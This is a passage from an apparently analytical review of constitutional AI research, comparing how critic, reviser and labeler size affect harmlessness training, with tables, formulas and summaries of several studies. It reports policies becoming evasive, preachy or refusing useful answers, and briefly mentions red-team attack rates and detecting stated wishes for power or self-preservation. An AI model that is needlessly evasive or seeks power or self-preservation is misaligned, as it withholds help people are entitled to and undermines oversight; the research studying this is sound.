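The real effect is unknown, but there are signs that it was substantial. The human-feedback policy's harmlessness Elo fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive and that the judges were penalizing it for this. They also believe the new instruction explains why its lead in harmlessness over the helpful-only policy was much smaller than in their earlier work.

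A second measure of harm supports this reading. The researchers trained a language model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful red teamers would say they had been at getting a harmful response from a model. They used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. On this scale, the human-feedback policy became steadily less harmful during training, as did both constitutional RL policies. Workers may grade differently, but if the scores are roughly right, some of the fall in the Elo score was a penalty for evasion. The paper's appendix also supports this reading. After comparing sample answers, Bai and colleagues describe the constitutional policy with reasoning as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" than the human-feedback policies.

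If crowdworkers had followed the new instruction when labeling, their labels probably would not have produced the same evasive policy, or at least not one as evasive. In that case, much of the constitutional policy's advantage would come from a better description of the desired behavior, which either kind of labeler could have followed. AI feedback does make it easier to change that description. When the constitutional policies became preachy or accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and the answers seemed to improve. Changing the human labels would have meant collecting new ones, and avoiding that work was one of the reasons they gave for developing the method.

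### Which explanations remain

The clearest comparison is between SL-CAI and the constitutional RL policies, which started as copies of it and became more harmless through reinforcement learning. Human helpfulness labels are unlikely to be the cause, because the helpful-only policy became more harmful as it trained. The likely cause is the AI harmlessness labels, and for the 52-billion-parameter policy, the labeler was probably the same size as the policy. This is good evidence that AI feedback can reduce harm without a larger labeler or human harmlessness labels.

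The supervised stage can't explain all of RL-CAI's lead over the human-feedback policy, since SL-CAI scored below that policy on harmlessness. It could still explain part of the lead, because reinforcement learning might work better from SL-CAI than from a pretrained model, regardless of which labels trained the reward model. No arm tested this by combining SL-CAI with human harmlessness labels.

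Lee and colleagues wrote that the constitutional AI study "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback". This is correct in the sense relevant here, although the study has a human-feedback arm. The human-feedback and constitutional policies also differed in everything else in the table, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the method. The experiment can't measure the effect of labeler strength either, because no two of its labelers differed only in strength. Bai and colleagues needed neither measurement, because they were trying to show that the technique worked without human harmlessness labels.

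The researchers could have answered much of the question about the method by adding one more arm, in which crowdworkers labeled the same SL-CAI answer pairs following the same 16 principles and another copy of SL-CAI was trained on those labels. If that policy had matched the constitutional ones, the principles and the supervised stage would be the likely reasons for their success. If it had done clearly worse, the AI labels themselves would explain more of that success.

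## Critiques and revisions written by small and large models

Constitutional AI relies on a model's judgment before anyone collects preference labels. In the supervised stage, a critic identifies the problems in a harmful answer, a reviser rewrites the answer, and the policy learns to imitate the result. Bai and colleagues used the same helpful-only model as critic and reviser, so using a larger model changed both at once. Measuring the effect of the critic's strength requires varying the critic separately from the reviser.

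### From a harmful request to a training example

In Bai and colleagues' example of the neighbor's wifi, the model first recommends an app for breaking in. The researchers then ask it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises the user against breaking in for the same reasons.

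The researchers then dropped the first answer and the critique, and attached the revision to the user's question. The result had the same form as the original exchange, so they could repeat the critique and revision with another principle. Models sometimes wrote a critique when the prompt called for a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples.

Four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts produced about 730,000 revisions. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a pretrained model generated the rest. Fine-tuning used the revisions from every round, along with about 270,000 ordinary helpful answers. The policy is not trained on the critiques, so a critique affects the policy only if it changes the revision.

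A weak critic can make revisions worse in several ways. It might miss the harm in recommending the app, which gives the reviser little reason to remove the recommendation. It might treat a question about resetting one's own router as hacking and lead the reviser to replace a useful answer with a refusal. Or it might recognize the harm but not describe a better answer, so the reviser writes only "I can't help with that". A policy trained on many such revisions would learn to be evasive.

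The reviser can make up for some of these errors because the revision request includes an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, even when the critique is useless.

### With and without a critique

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was necessary by having models of several sizes revise their answers without one. A single 52-billion-parameter reward model scored the revisions for harmlessness. Small models' revisions generally scored higher when they followed a critique, while large models' revisions scored about the same either way, with at most a slight advantage for critiques. The researchers kept them anyway because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

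The largest critics helped the least, although they should have helped the most if the supervised stage worked mainly by drawing on a strong critic's insight. A large model may work out what is wrong with an answer while rewriting it, whereas a small one benefits from putting the problem into words first. The scores may also have hit a ceiling, since Bai and colleagues warn that reward models become less reliable at high scores. Because the critic and reviser increased in size together, the test can't show whether a large critic would have helped a small reviser.

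With the 52-billion-parameter model, critiques probably did little to make the revisions more harmless, though the reviser's ability could still have mattered a great deal.

The critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, which also suggests that the reviser didn't depend on them much. In the example about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision already describes theft as unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The next critique describes this answer as perfect. The one after that states that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The last critique is that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, though nobody had mentioned children. The final revision no longer mentions that stealing is illegal.

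Bai and colleagues found more generally that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made small changes. Average harmlessness scores still rose with each of the four rounds, while scores from a reward model trained only on helpfulness fell. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, though the researchers thought it made the revisions more varied.

### Spotting a flaw and stating it

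A few months earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had studied self-critique on a task where flaws are harder to see. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained models to summarize one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. In one example, a model's summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom but omits that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. A critique identifies the omission, and the revised summary includes the missing detail.

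Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries had fewer obvious flaws to find. Small models' revisions were hardly better than the originals, with or without a critique, while large models improved their summaries both ways. Revising from a critique appeared to give better results than revising directly only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the one that the model rated most helpful.

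In Bai and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, critiques helped small models most. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An instruction to remove illegal advice is enough to identify the flaw in an answer about shoplifting, but no general instruction would lead a reviser to mention Minecraft. A critic's strength should matter more when flaws are hard to find, as they may be with harms subtler than those in the 2022 prompts.

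Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models can explain all the flaws they can detect. They sampled two summaries from a model and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued both summaries, people judged the critiques, and the summary with the less serious valid criticism was kept. If the model could put everything it detected into words, the two methods should do about equally well. But the model's flaw estimates selected better summaries, and this advantage stayed roughly constant as models grew.

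The result suggests that models could detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention, but a model might instead recognize a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed without identifying the flaw. The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than flaw estimates on addition and reading comprehension.

In constitutional AI, a model may be a useful labeler even if it is a poor critic, because a labeler only has to pick the less harmful answer, while a critic has to say what is wrong with an answer.

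### Small models as their own critics

Later work on small models found a similar gap. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025), four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 90 harmful prompts, critiqued their answers and revised them once. The researchers had first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse through abliteration, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activations. They did not train any model on the revisions, so any failure came from the critic or the reviser rather than from training.

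The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B removed the most harm. One of them, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, eliminated harmful content in several of the six categories, though each category had only 15 prompts. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved much less. Their critiques often missed the harm, and some suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. The ordinary Llama model often identified the harm but then added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

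The models were all about the same size, so parameter count can't explain these differences. General knowledge doesn't explain them either, since the DeepSeek model scored 55.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 68–71% for the other three after abliteration. Chacón Menke and Phan think it helped that the DeepSeek model reasons before answering.

Qwen failed partly because it had been abliterated for the experiment. Abliteration reduced its score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, because it almost always replied that nothing was wrong. It still answered 82.1% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly, so it evidently retained some knowledge of harm but didn't use it when writing an open-ended critique. Chacón Menke and Phan didn't score the revisions for helpfulness, so their results can't show whether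 the safest models were also the least useful.

Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) compare a wider range of models in *Statutory AI*. They ran Bai and colleagues' four-round loop on 1,000 adversarial prompts, also without fine-tuning, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

| Model that answered, critiqued and revised | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% |
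| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% |

The critique and revision loop reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63% for Mistral, 74% for Qwen and 77% for Gemini. The larger models did better, but they were also newer, and each model acted as both critic and reviser. The differences therefore can't be attributed to the critiques.

Delage and colleagues also tried a single round in which the critic received relevant articles of the French penal code. This left 21.8% of Mistral's answers harmful, 5.0% of Qwen's and 3.6% of Gemini's. More specific guidance seems to have helped every model, though the revision instructions were also longer and stricter. Gemini had also sorted the prompts into legal categories so that each critic received the right articles, which means Mistral improved with some help from a stronger model.

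### Changing the critic alone

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the critic and the size of the reviser separately, using 1,000 writing tasks rather than harmful prompts. In one set of comparisons, the same model revised the same answer after reading a critique from a smaller or a larger critic. In the other, a smaller and a larger model revised the same answer using the same critique. The table gives the resulting improvements in writing quality on a 10-point scale.

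| Author of the first answer | Gain from a larger critic | Gain from a larger reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.06 (8B to 32B) | +0.38 (4B to 32B) |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.09 (8B to 32B) | +0.31 (8B to 32B) |
| Llama 3.2-3B | +0.13 (8B to 70B) | +0.56 (3B to 70B) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +0.15 (8B to 70B) | +0.32 (8B to 70B) |

The rows for the two 8-billion-parameter models show how much of the gain comes from the critic and how much from the reviser, as in the decomposition for labelers. Starting with an 8-billion-parameter model in both roles, one can replace the critic with the larger model and then the reviser. Replacing the critic accounts for about a quarter of the combined gain with Qwen and a third with Llama. The rest came from a reviser better able to carry out the advice, though replacing the reviser first might give a different split.

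Larger critics wrote better critiques, according to a judge given only the answer and the critique, but small revisers couldn't always use them. For a martial-arts story, an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and an 8-billion-parameter reviser largely made both changes. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending, but the same reviser carried out only isolated pieces. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem and caution that it doesn't mean smaller critics are generally better.

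They then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to write advice that an 8-billion-parameter reviser could use, and compared this advice with other kinds of feedback. The first answers averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain from revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
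| Critique from gpt-oss-120b, without special training | +1.49 |
| Critique from the trained 8B critic | +2.78 |

Revising without a critique produced about two-thirds of the gain from revising with gpt-oss-120b's critiques. Any study that compares revised answers only with the originals will therefore credit the critic with improvements that the reviser could have made alone. The trained critic is about a fifteenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, but its critiques improved the revisions much more than gpt-oss-120b's did.

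The small critic's advantage persisted when Kim and colleagues trained policies on the revisions. Human raters reached a majority verdict on 49 prompts. They preferred the policy trained with the small critic's critiques on 35, preferred the one trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques on 7, and judged the other 7 ties. But the small critic had been trained on rewards assigned by gpt-oss-120b, so the larger model's judgments still influenced that policy at an earlier stage.

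A critic can also be weaker than the model it critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model revised its answers using critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions.

Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, so the second attempt itself may account for some of the improvement. They also reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts per prompt, the model followed the instructions at least once on 77.8% of prompts without revision, 88.0% with these bad critiques and 90.8% with the normal ones. Much of the improvement evidently didn't require a good critique. On the science questions, however, the bad critiques eliminated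 the gain, which fits the idea that a critic's quality matters more when errors are hard to find.

### When the policy learns from its own revisions

A small policy might also fail to learn from the revisions, even if they are good. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran both stages of constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it critique and revise its answers to harmful prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. For the second stage, GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers, and Zhang trained the model with DPO on about 5,000 of these preferences.

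Attacks from a red-teaming dataset succeeded 71% of the time against the instruction-tuned model and 42% of the time against the final policy. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the decline in the second turn. The reduction in successful attacks can't be credited to self-critique alone, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, supplied the preference labels. Zhang doesn't report how the policy performed before the stage that used those labels.

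The self-critiques varied in quality. When a user asked which bank robbers had been most successful at getting away with it, the model began a list of historical robbers. According to its critique, nothing in the content was offensive, but the hint of admiration in the question was a problem. The revision opened with remarks about the seriousness of crime instead of the list, which made the answer less useful without removing any obvious danger.

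The final policy also had a more visible fault, sometimes ending an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day, with a smiley each time. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions used for fine-tuning. The critiques weren't in the training data, so the immediate source was the reviser, and the policy turned the repeated emojis into repeated sentences.

Zhang attributes the problem to the policy's small size and argues that a larger model would have generalized better, as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model apparently did. But Anthropic's model learned from revisions by a much larger reviser than Zhang's, and those revisions may not have contained the same errors. Training a large policy on Zhang's revisions would show whether size protects against the errors, and a small policy's ability to learn the task could be tested by training Llama 3-8B on clean revisions. Zhang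 ran neither test, and proposes having a more advanced model clean up the revisions. That might produce a better policy, but it would also add help from a stronger model, whereas a simple filter for repeated emojis would not.

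## How agreement with human judgments changes with labeler size

The simplest measure of a labeler's strength is how often it picks the answer that people picked. In early tests at Anthropic and Google, larger models agreed with people more often. Larger models still tend to be more accurate, but among reward models tested in 2025, training often mattered more than size.

### The two early measurements

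To see whether AI labels were worth trying, Bai and colleagues checked whether models could recognize the better of two answers. They started with 221 comparisons that they had written and ranked for an earlier paper. Models got well over 90% of these right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms. In some of the new comparisons, the worse answer is evasive. The human judgments in this test therefore come from the researchers, not from crowdworkers.

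Bai and colleagues gave the 438 questions to pretrained models of several sizes in multiple-choice form, and compared the results with those of preference models trained on human labels. Accuracy rose with model size. Writing out their reasoning significantly improved the larger models' accuracy, and averaging over five separate rationales improved it slightly more. They concluded that models using written reasoning were becoming competitive with the human-trained preference models, and that models above 52 billion parameters would probably match them.

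With 438 questions, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the test can show a broad trend but can't reliably rank models of similar size. The test also put the human-trained preference models at a disadvantage, because crowdworkers' labels had often rewarded evasive answers, and on some of the new questions preferring an evasive answer is scored as a mistake.

Lee and colleagues measured how often three sizes of PaLM 2 agreed with ordinary annotators on the Reddit summaries. They also counted how often each model chose the same position again after they swapped the order of the summaries.

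| Labeler | Agreement with annotators | Same position chosen twice | Position it usually favored in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the Large model beat chance by 28 points, more than twice the Extra-Small model's 12.7. All three agreement rates are for the pairs on which the annotators were highly confident.

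Agreement also depended on the prompt. With the Large model as labeler, agreement on summaries ranged from 69.8%, for a detailed rubric with eight worked examples, to 78.0%, for the same rubric with a request for reasoning and no examples. That range is about twice the gap between the Large and Small models. Lee and colleagues chose the prompt that worked best with the Large model, and it may have suited the smaller models less.

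Reasoning improved the Large model's agreement only modestly. On summaries, it added 1.4 points with a short prompt and 0.6 with the rubric. On harmlessness, it added 1.2 points with the short prompt and nothing with the detailed one. Averaging over several rationales lowered agreement, unlike in Bai and colleagues' test. With 16 rationales sampled at the highest randomness setting, agreement fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the sampled rationales were of lower quality. In one of them, the model attributed a detail about a parasite to the wrong summary.

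### Position bias

The Extra-Small model picked the same position twice in 56% of pairs, and 99% of those repeated choices went to the second summary, so it was often responding to the order of the summaries rather than to their content. A labeler that chose at random would also pick the same position twice in half of all pairs, but its repeated choices would be split about evenly between first and second.

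Averaging the two queries removes most of the harm. Suppose a labeler's preference for summary A, based on content, is $d$ on the log-odds scale, and whichever summary comes first gets an extra push of $b$. The averaged probability of choosing A is then

$$\bar P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big]$$

If $d$ is zero, the two terms add up to 1 for any $b$, so the label is exactly 50-50. If $d$ is positive, the average is above 50%, however large the bias. A single query would pick the wrong summary whenever the bias was against the better one and larger than $d$.

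The averaged label can still be very weak. Suppose $d$ is 0.5 and the bias toward the second position is 3. The labeler gives A a probability of 8% when A comes first and 97% when it comes second. The average is 52%, compared with 62% without the bias. The argument also depends on the bias being equally strong in both orders, which it may not be in real models.

Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias partly explains the smaller models' lower agreement. How much it explains depends on how often the averaged label matches the annotators' choice when a model picks the same position in both orderings of a pair. If it matches half the time, the overall figures imply that the Large, Small and Extra-Small models agreed with annotators on 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs. Nearly all of the Extra-Small model's deficit relative to Small would then come from position bias. If it matches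 60% of the time, the figures become 82%, 77% and 66%, and most of the deficit remains even on pairs where the model was consistent. Separate agreement rates for the consistent and inconsistent pairs would show how much of the deficit comes from position bias.

### What random errors cost

A less accurate labeler can still train a good reward model if its errors are random and there are enough labels. To estimate how many, let $z$ be +1 if the first answer is really better and −1 if the second is, and let $\ell$ be the label, which is right with probability $p$. The average label is

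$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid z] = p\,z + (1-p)(-z) = (2p-1)\,z$$

A perfect labeler gives the full signal, and a labeler at 50% gives none. Averaging over $n$ labels reduces the random noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the ratio of signal to noise the same, the number of labels has to grow roughly as

$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

The value of $2p-1$ is 0.56 for the Large model and 0.254 for the Extra-Small model, so the Extra-Small model needs $(0.56/0.254)^2$, or about 4.9, times as many labels as the Large model. The Small model needs only about 1.4 times as many.

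Suppose a feature matters only a little, so that a summary mentioning the shared family card is better than one that doesn't 55% of the time. With perfect labels, about 400 such pairs are enough to put the measured share two standard errors above 50%. The Large model's random errors reduce the share to 52.8%, which raises the number of pairs needed to about 1,280. The Extra-Small model's errors reduce it to 51.3%, which raises the number to about 6,200.

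The formula works best for weak features like this one. It treats every label as a choice of one response over the other, with the same chance of error on every pair. Position bias makes errors more likely on some pairs than others, which may help the small labeler because a developer can find the pairs where it contradicts itself when the order is swapped. If its labels on those pairs are no better than chance, discarding such pairs from both datasets means the Extra-Small model needs about 2.6 times as many labels as the larger model, instead of 4.9 times.

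Taking the annotators' choices as the truth matters less than one might expect. Suppose that annotators are right with probability $h$ and that their errors are independent of the model's. The measured agreement rate $a$ then satisfies

$$2a-1 = (2p-1)(2h-1)$$

Human error shrinks both models' figures by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If annotators are right 90% of the time, the Large model's true accuracy is 85% and the Extra-Small model's is about 66%, but the Extra-Small model still needs 4.9 times as many labels.

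Buying those extra labels makes sense only if a label from the small model, including the cost of producing a new answer pair, costs less than about a fifth as much as one from the large model. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the labelers seems to have shrunk in training even without extra labels. The Large and Extra-Small models differed by 15.3 points in agreement with human judgments, but the reward models trained on their labels differed by only 7.8 points on held-out human preferences. The two tests used different pairs, so the comparison is rough.

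### Errors that more labels don't fix

The calculation fails when a labeler makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the fuller summary gives a wrong price in one pair out of ten, and the labeler never checks prices and always picks the fuller summary. If it gets all the remaining pairs right, it agrees with careful annotators 90% of the time, more often than any of the PaLM 2 models.

On the pairs with a wrong price, however, $p$ is zero and $2p-1$ is −1, so every label pushes the reward model in the wrong direction at full strength. Ten times as many labels would include ten times as many of these mistakes, and the reward model would learn the wrong preference more firmly. Given enough labels from a labeler with 78% accuracy and purely random errors, the reward model would learn the right preference even on these pairs. A labeler with a higher agreement rate can therefore be worse to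 train on.

Position bias is also systematic, but it does less damage than ignoring prices. If the order of the summaries is random, a preference for the second one is unrelated to their content, so over many pairs it acts like noise. A preference for longer or more confident answers is tied to content, and neither swapping the order nor adding labels removes it. Lee and colleagues' agreement rates show that the larger PaLM 2 models made fewer errors in total, but not how many of the remaining errors were systematic.

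### Short principles and large models

A labeler's accuracy might also depend on how much guidance it needs. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn harmless behavior from little more than "do what's best for humanity". Their general constitution has nine short questions on that theme, such as which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Their specific constitution targets five traits, including a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

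In both cases, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers. Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, on the labels. They then tested whether these models scored harmless statements above ones expressing the unwanted traits. The general constitution appeared to work only for the largest preference model.

The labeler had 175 billion parameters in every run, while the preference model trained on its labels varied in size. The results therefore don't show that only large labelers can apply a short principle. Results with the specific constitution also jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters, so the need for a large preference model wasn't limited to short principles. A veiled wish for power may be hard to learn to recognize from any set of labels. Even the smaller preference models trained with the general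 constitution detected ordinary harmfulness fairly well. The largest of these models beat a preference model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed about which answer was less harmful.

Kundu and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the answer pairs, using the specific constitution. The best preference model was trained on pairs from the smallest model, which had 6.4 billion parameters; pairs from models with 22 or 175 billion gave worse results. They think the smallest model's answers may have been more varied, which would give the labeler clearer contrasts to judge.

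Testing whether small labelers need more specific guidance would require giving both constitutions to labelers of several sizes. Lee and colleagues varied the guidance for only one size, the Large model. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, a detailed rubric raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%, but agreement barely changed on helpfulness (67.8% to 67.6%) and harmlessness (69.4% to 70.1%). A definition of "harmful" may add little for a labeler that has already learned the word's meaning. It is unknown whether the Extra-Small model would have gained more from the rubric.

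Short principles also leave more interpretation to the labeler. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment methods with legal interpretation, notes that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, and that any resulting bias is hard to detect before deployment. Two equally capable labelers with different training could therefore apply the same short principle differently. Swapping one for the other in an experiment would change the values behind the labels as well as their accuracy.

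### Size and accuracy on newer tests

Agreement with annotators becomes less informative as labelers approach the rate at which people agree with each other. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used questions with more objective answers in *RewardBench 2*. Each of their 1,865 prompts, apart from those in a category for ties, has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. For example, they checked instruction-following with programs, and math answers by majority vote and then by hand. Two language models judged factual accuracy, so part of the benchmark still relies on AI judgments.

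Most of the models in the results are reward models trained on preference data, rather than general models prompted to act as labelers. Within a family, the larger model scored higher.

| Reward models | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3 | 75.5 (4B) | 78.4 (8B) | +2.9 |
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 74.7 (3B) | 84.1 (8B) | +9.4 |
| Malik and colleagues, on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.8 (8B) | 76.1 (70B) | +3.3 |
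| Malik and colleagues, on Tulu 3 SFT | 68.2 (8B) | 72.2 (70B) | +4.0 |

Training could matter more than a ninefold increase in size. Malik and colleagues built one 8-billion-parameter reward model on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 and another on the Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow requests. The first scored 64.9 and the second 72.8. An earlier Skywork reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.1, 11 points below its successor. That successor outscored every other model, including several with 70 billion parameters or more.

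The gains from size were also uneven. These are the scores by subject for Malik and colleagues' own models.

| Subject | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B to 70B | Tulu 3 SFT, 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 to 81.3 | 73.3 to 80.8 |
| Math | 61.7 to 69.9 | 57.9 to 67.8 |
| Ties (several right answers) | 76.4 to 88.3 | 60.6 to 83.1 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 to 41.9 | 38.8 to 36.9 |
| Safety | 89.6 to 88.4 | 89.8 to 86.9 |
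| Focus (staying on the question) | 90.7 to 86.5 | 88.9 to 77.8 |

The larger models did better where knowledge or calculation helps, but no better on safety. If the same is true of prompted labelers, labeler size should explain more of a gain in factual helpfulness than of a gain in harmlessness. The evidence for this is thin, because Malik and colleagues tried more training settings at 8 billion parameters and reported the best result for each model, which favors the smaller models. The two larger Skywork models were also exceptions, improving on safety by 1.8 and 3.6 points.

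The safety questions are also fairly blunt. In one, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the right answer is the refusal. Each question has one refusal and three answers that comply, so a labeler that always preferred refusals would do very well. Bai and colleagues' harder questions, some of which penalize evasion, might show a larger effect of size.

General models prompted to judge the answers scored well, though not highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5, the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash 77.7 and Claude Opus 4 76.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, had the best math score among the leading models, 89.8 against 77.6 for the top Skywork model, but on focus it scored only 80.5 against Skywork's 98.4. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most on problems that take several steps to solve, though the two models differ in many other ways. The scores date from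 mid-2025 and exclude stronger models released since. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test prompted judges, with and without written guidance.

A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with them. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality if they came from the same model lineage as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on a different version of Llama, often failed to improve the policy.

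## One policy trained with a large and with a same-size labeler

Training the same policy with labelers of different strengths tests the value of a stronger labeler more directly than comparing agreement rates or benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on human labels, on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large and, for summarization only, on labels from a model of its own size. In human evaluations, training on the large model's labels matched training on human labels on two tasks and beat it on harmlessness. Using the same-size labeler instead made little measurable difference to the summaries, but its effect on harmlessness is unknown.

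### Human labels against a large labeler

Every policy and reward model started from a version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For summarization, the researchers used 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which have over 40,000 training comparisons each.

Evaluators then ranked answers from several policies, without ties, and the researchers converted the rankings into win rates. Many answers in the harmlessness task were equally safe, so for that task the evaluators rated each answer separately as harmful or harmless.

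| Result | Human labels | PaLM 2 Large's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the SFT model | 73% | 71% |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Same, corrected for length (SFT model: 64%) | 78% | 91% |

In direct comparisons, the AI-labeled policy won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness, and neither rate was significantly different from an even split. Its lead in harmlessness was statistically significant.

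The length correction matters because evaluators often prefer longer summaries, and both trained policies wrote longer ones than the SFT model, averaging about 160 characters against 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts an evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. This removed about half of each policy's lead on summaries. The correction probably also removed some real difference in quality, since a longer summary can include more of the post.

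Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. Some summaries from the policy trained on human labels contained invented details, such as an age of 20 that appears nowhere in the post, while the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, there was no significant difference between the two in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Replacing the large labeler

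For the size control, Lee and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 Large with an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 Extra-Small and kept the rest of the summarization experiment the same. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 68% of the time, against 71% with the large labeler (p = 0.07). After the length correction, both figures were 59%. With the same-size labeler as the reference $s_0$, the earlier decomposition gives:

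| Effect on win rate over the SFT model | Raw | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Method (same-size labeler minus people) | −5 points | −2 points |
| Strength (large labeler minus same-size labeler) | +3 points | 0 points |
| Total (large labeler minus people) | −2 points | −2 points |

On summaries, AI feedback had no advantage over human feedback for labeler strength to explain. Taken at face value, the raw figures show that switching from people to a same-size model lowered the result by 5 points and a stronger labeler recovered 3 of them, but the corrected figures show no difference that labeler strength could explain.

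AI feedback produced a large gain over the SFT model, and most of that gain didn't require a large labeler. The policy trained with the large labeler had a win rate 21 points above the 50% expected from an even contest, and the policy trained with the same-size labeler was 18 points above it. After the correction, both were 9 points above 50%.

A stronger model may still have helped the same-size policy. To choose the final version of each policy, the researchers took four snapshots with high rewards, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their answers with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. They don't name the language model. Helping to choose among four snapshots is a much smaller contribution than supplying all the labels.

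### Could the ratings have detected a difference?

A difference of 3 points is hard to detect. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 71% and 68%, gives the number of comparisons needed for each policy:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.71(0.29)+0.68(0.32)\big]}{(0.71-0.68)^2} \approx 3{,}700$$

That makes 7,400 independent comparisons for the two policies. The whole study had only about 2,000 rating instances, each with one prompt and several answers, to cover all three tasks and every extra experiment. Three people rated each instance, but three ratings of the same pair of summaries provide less information than one rating for each of three different pairs.

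The reported 3-point difference with p = 0.07 implies roughly 1,500 comparisons per policy. It would be hard to get that many from 2,000 shared instances unless the test counted each evaluator's verdict separately, in which case the real uncertainty is larger. Even if the p-value is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of labeler strength runs from about zero to 6 points. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the two labelers were equally good.

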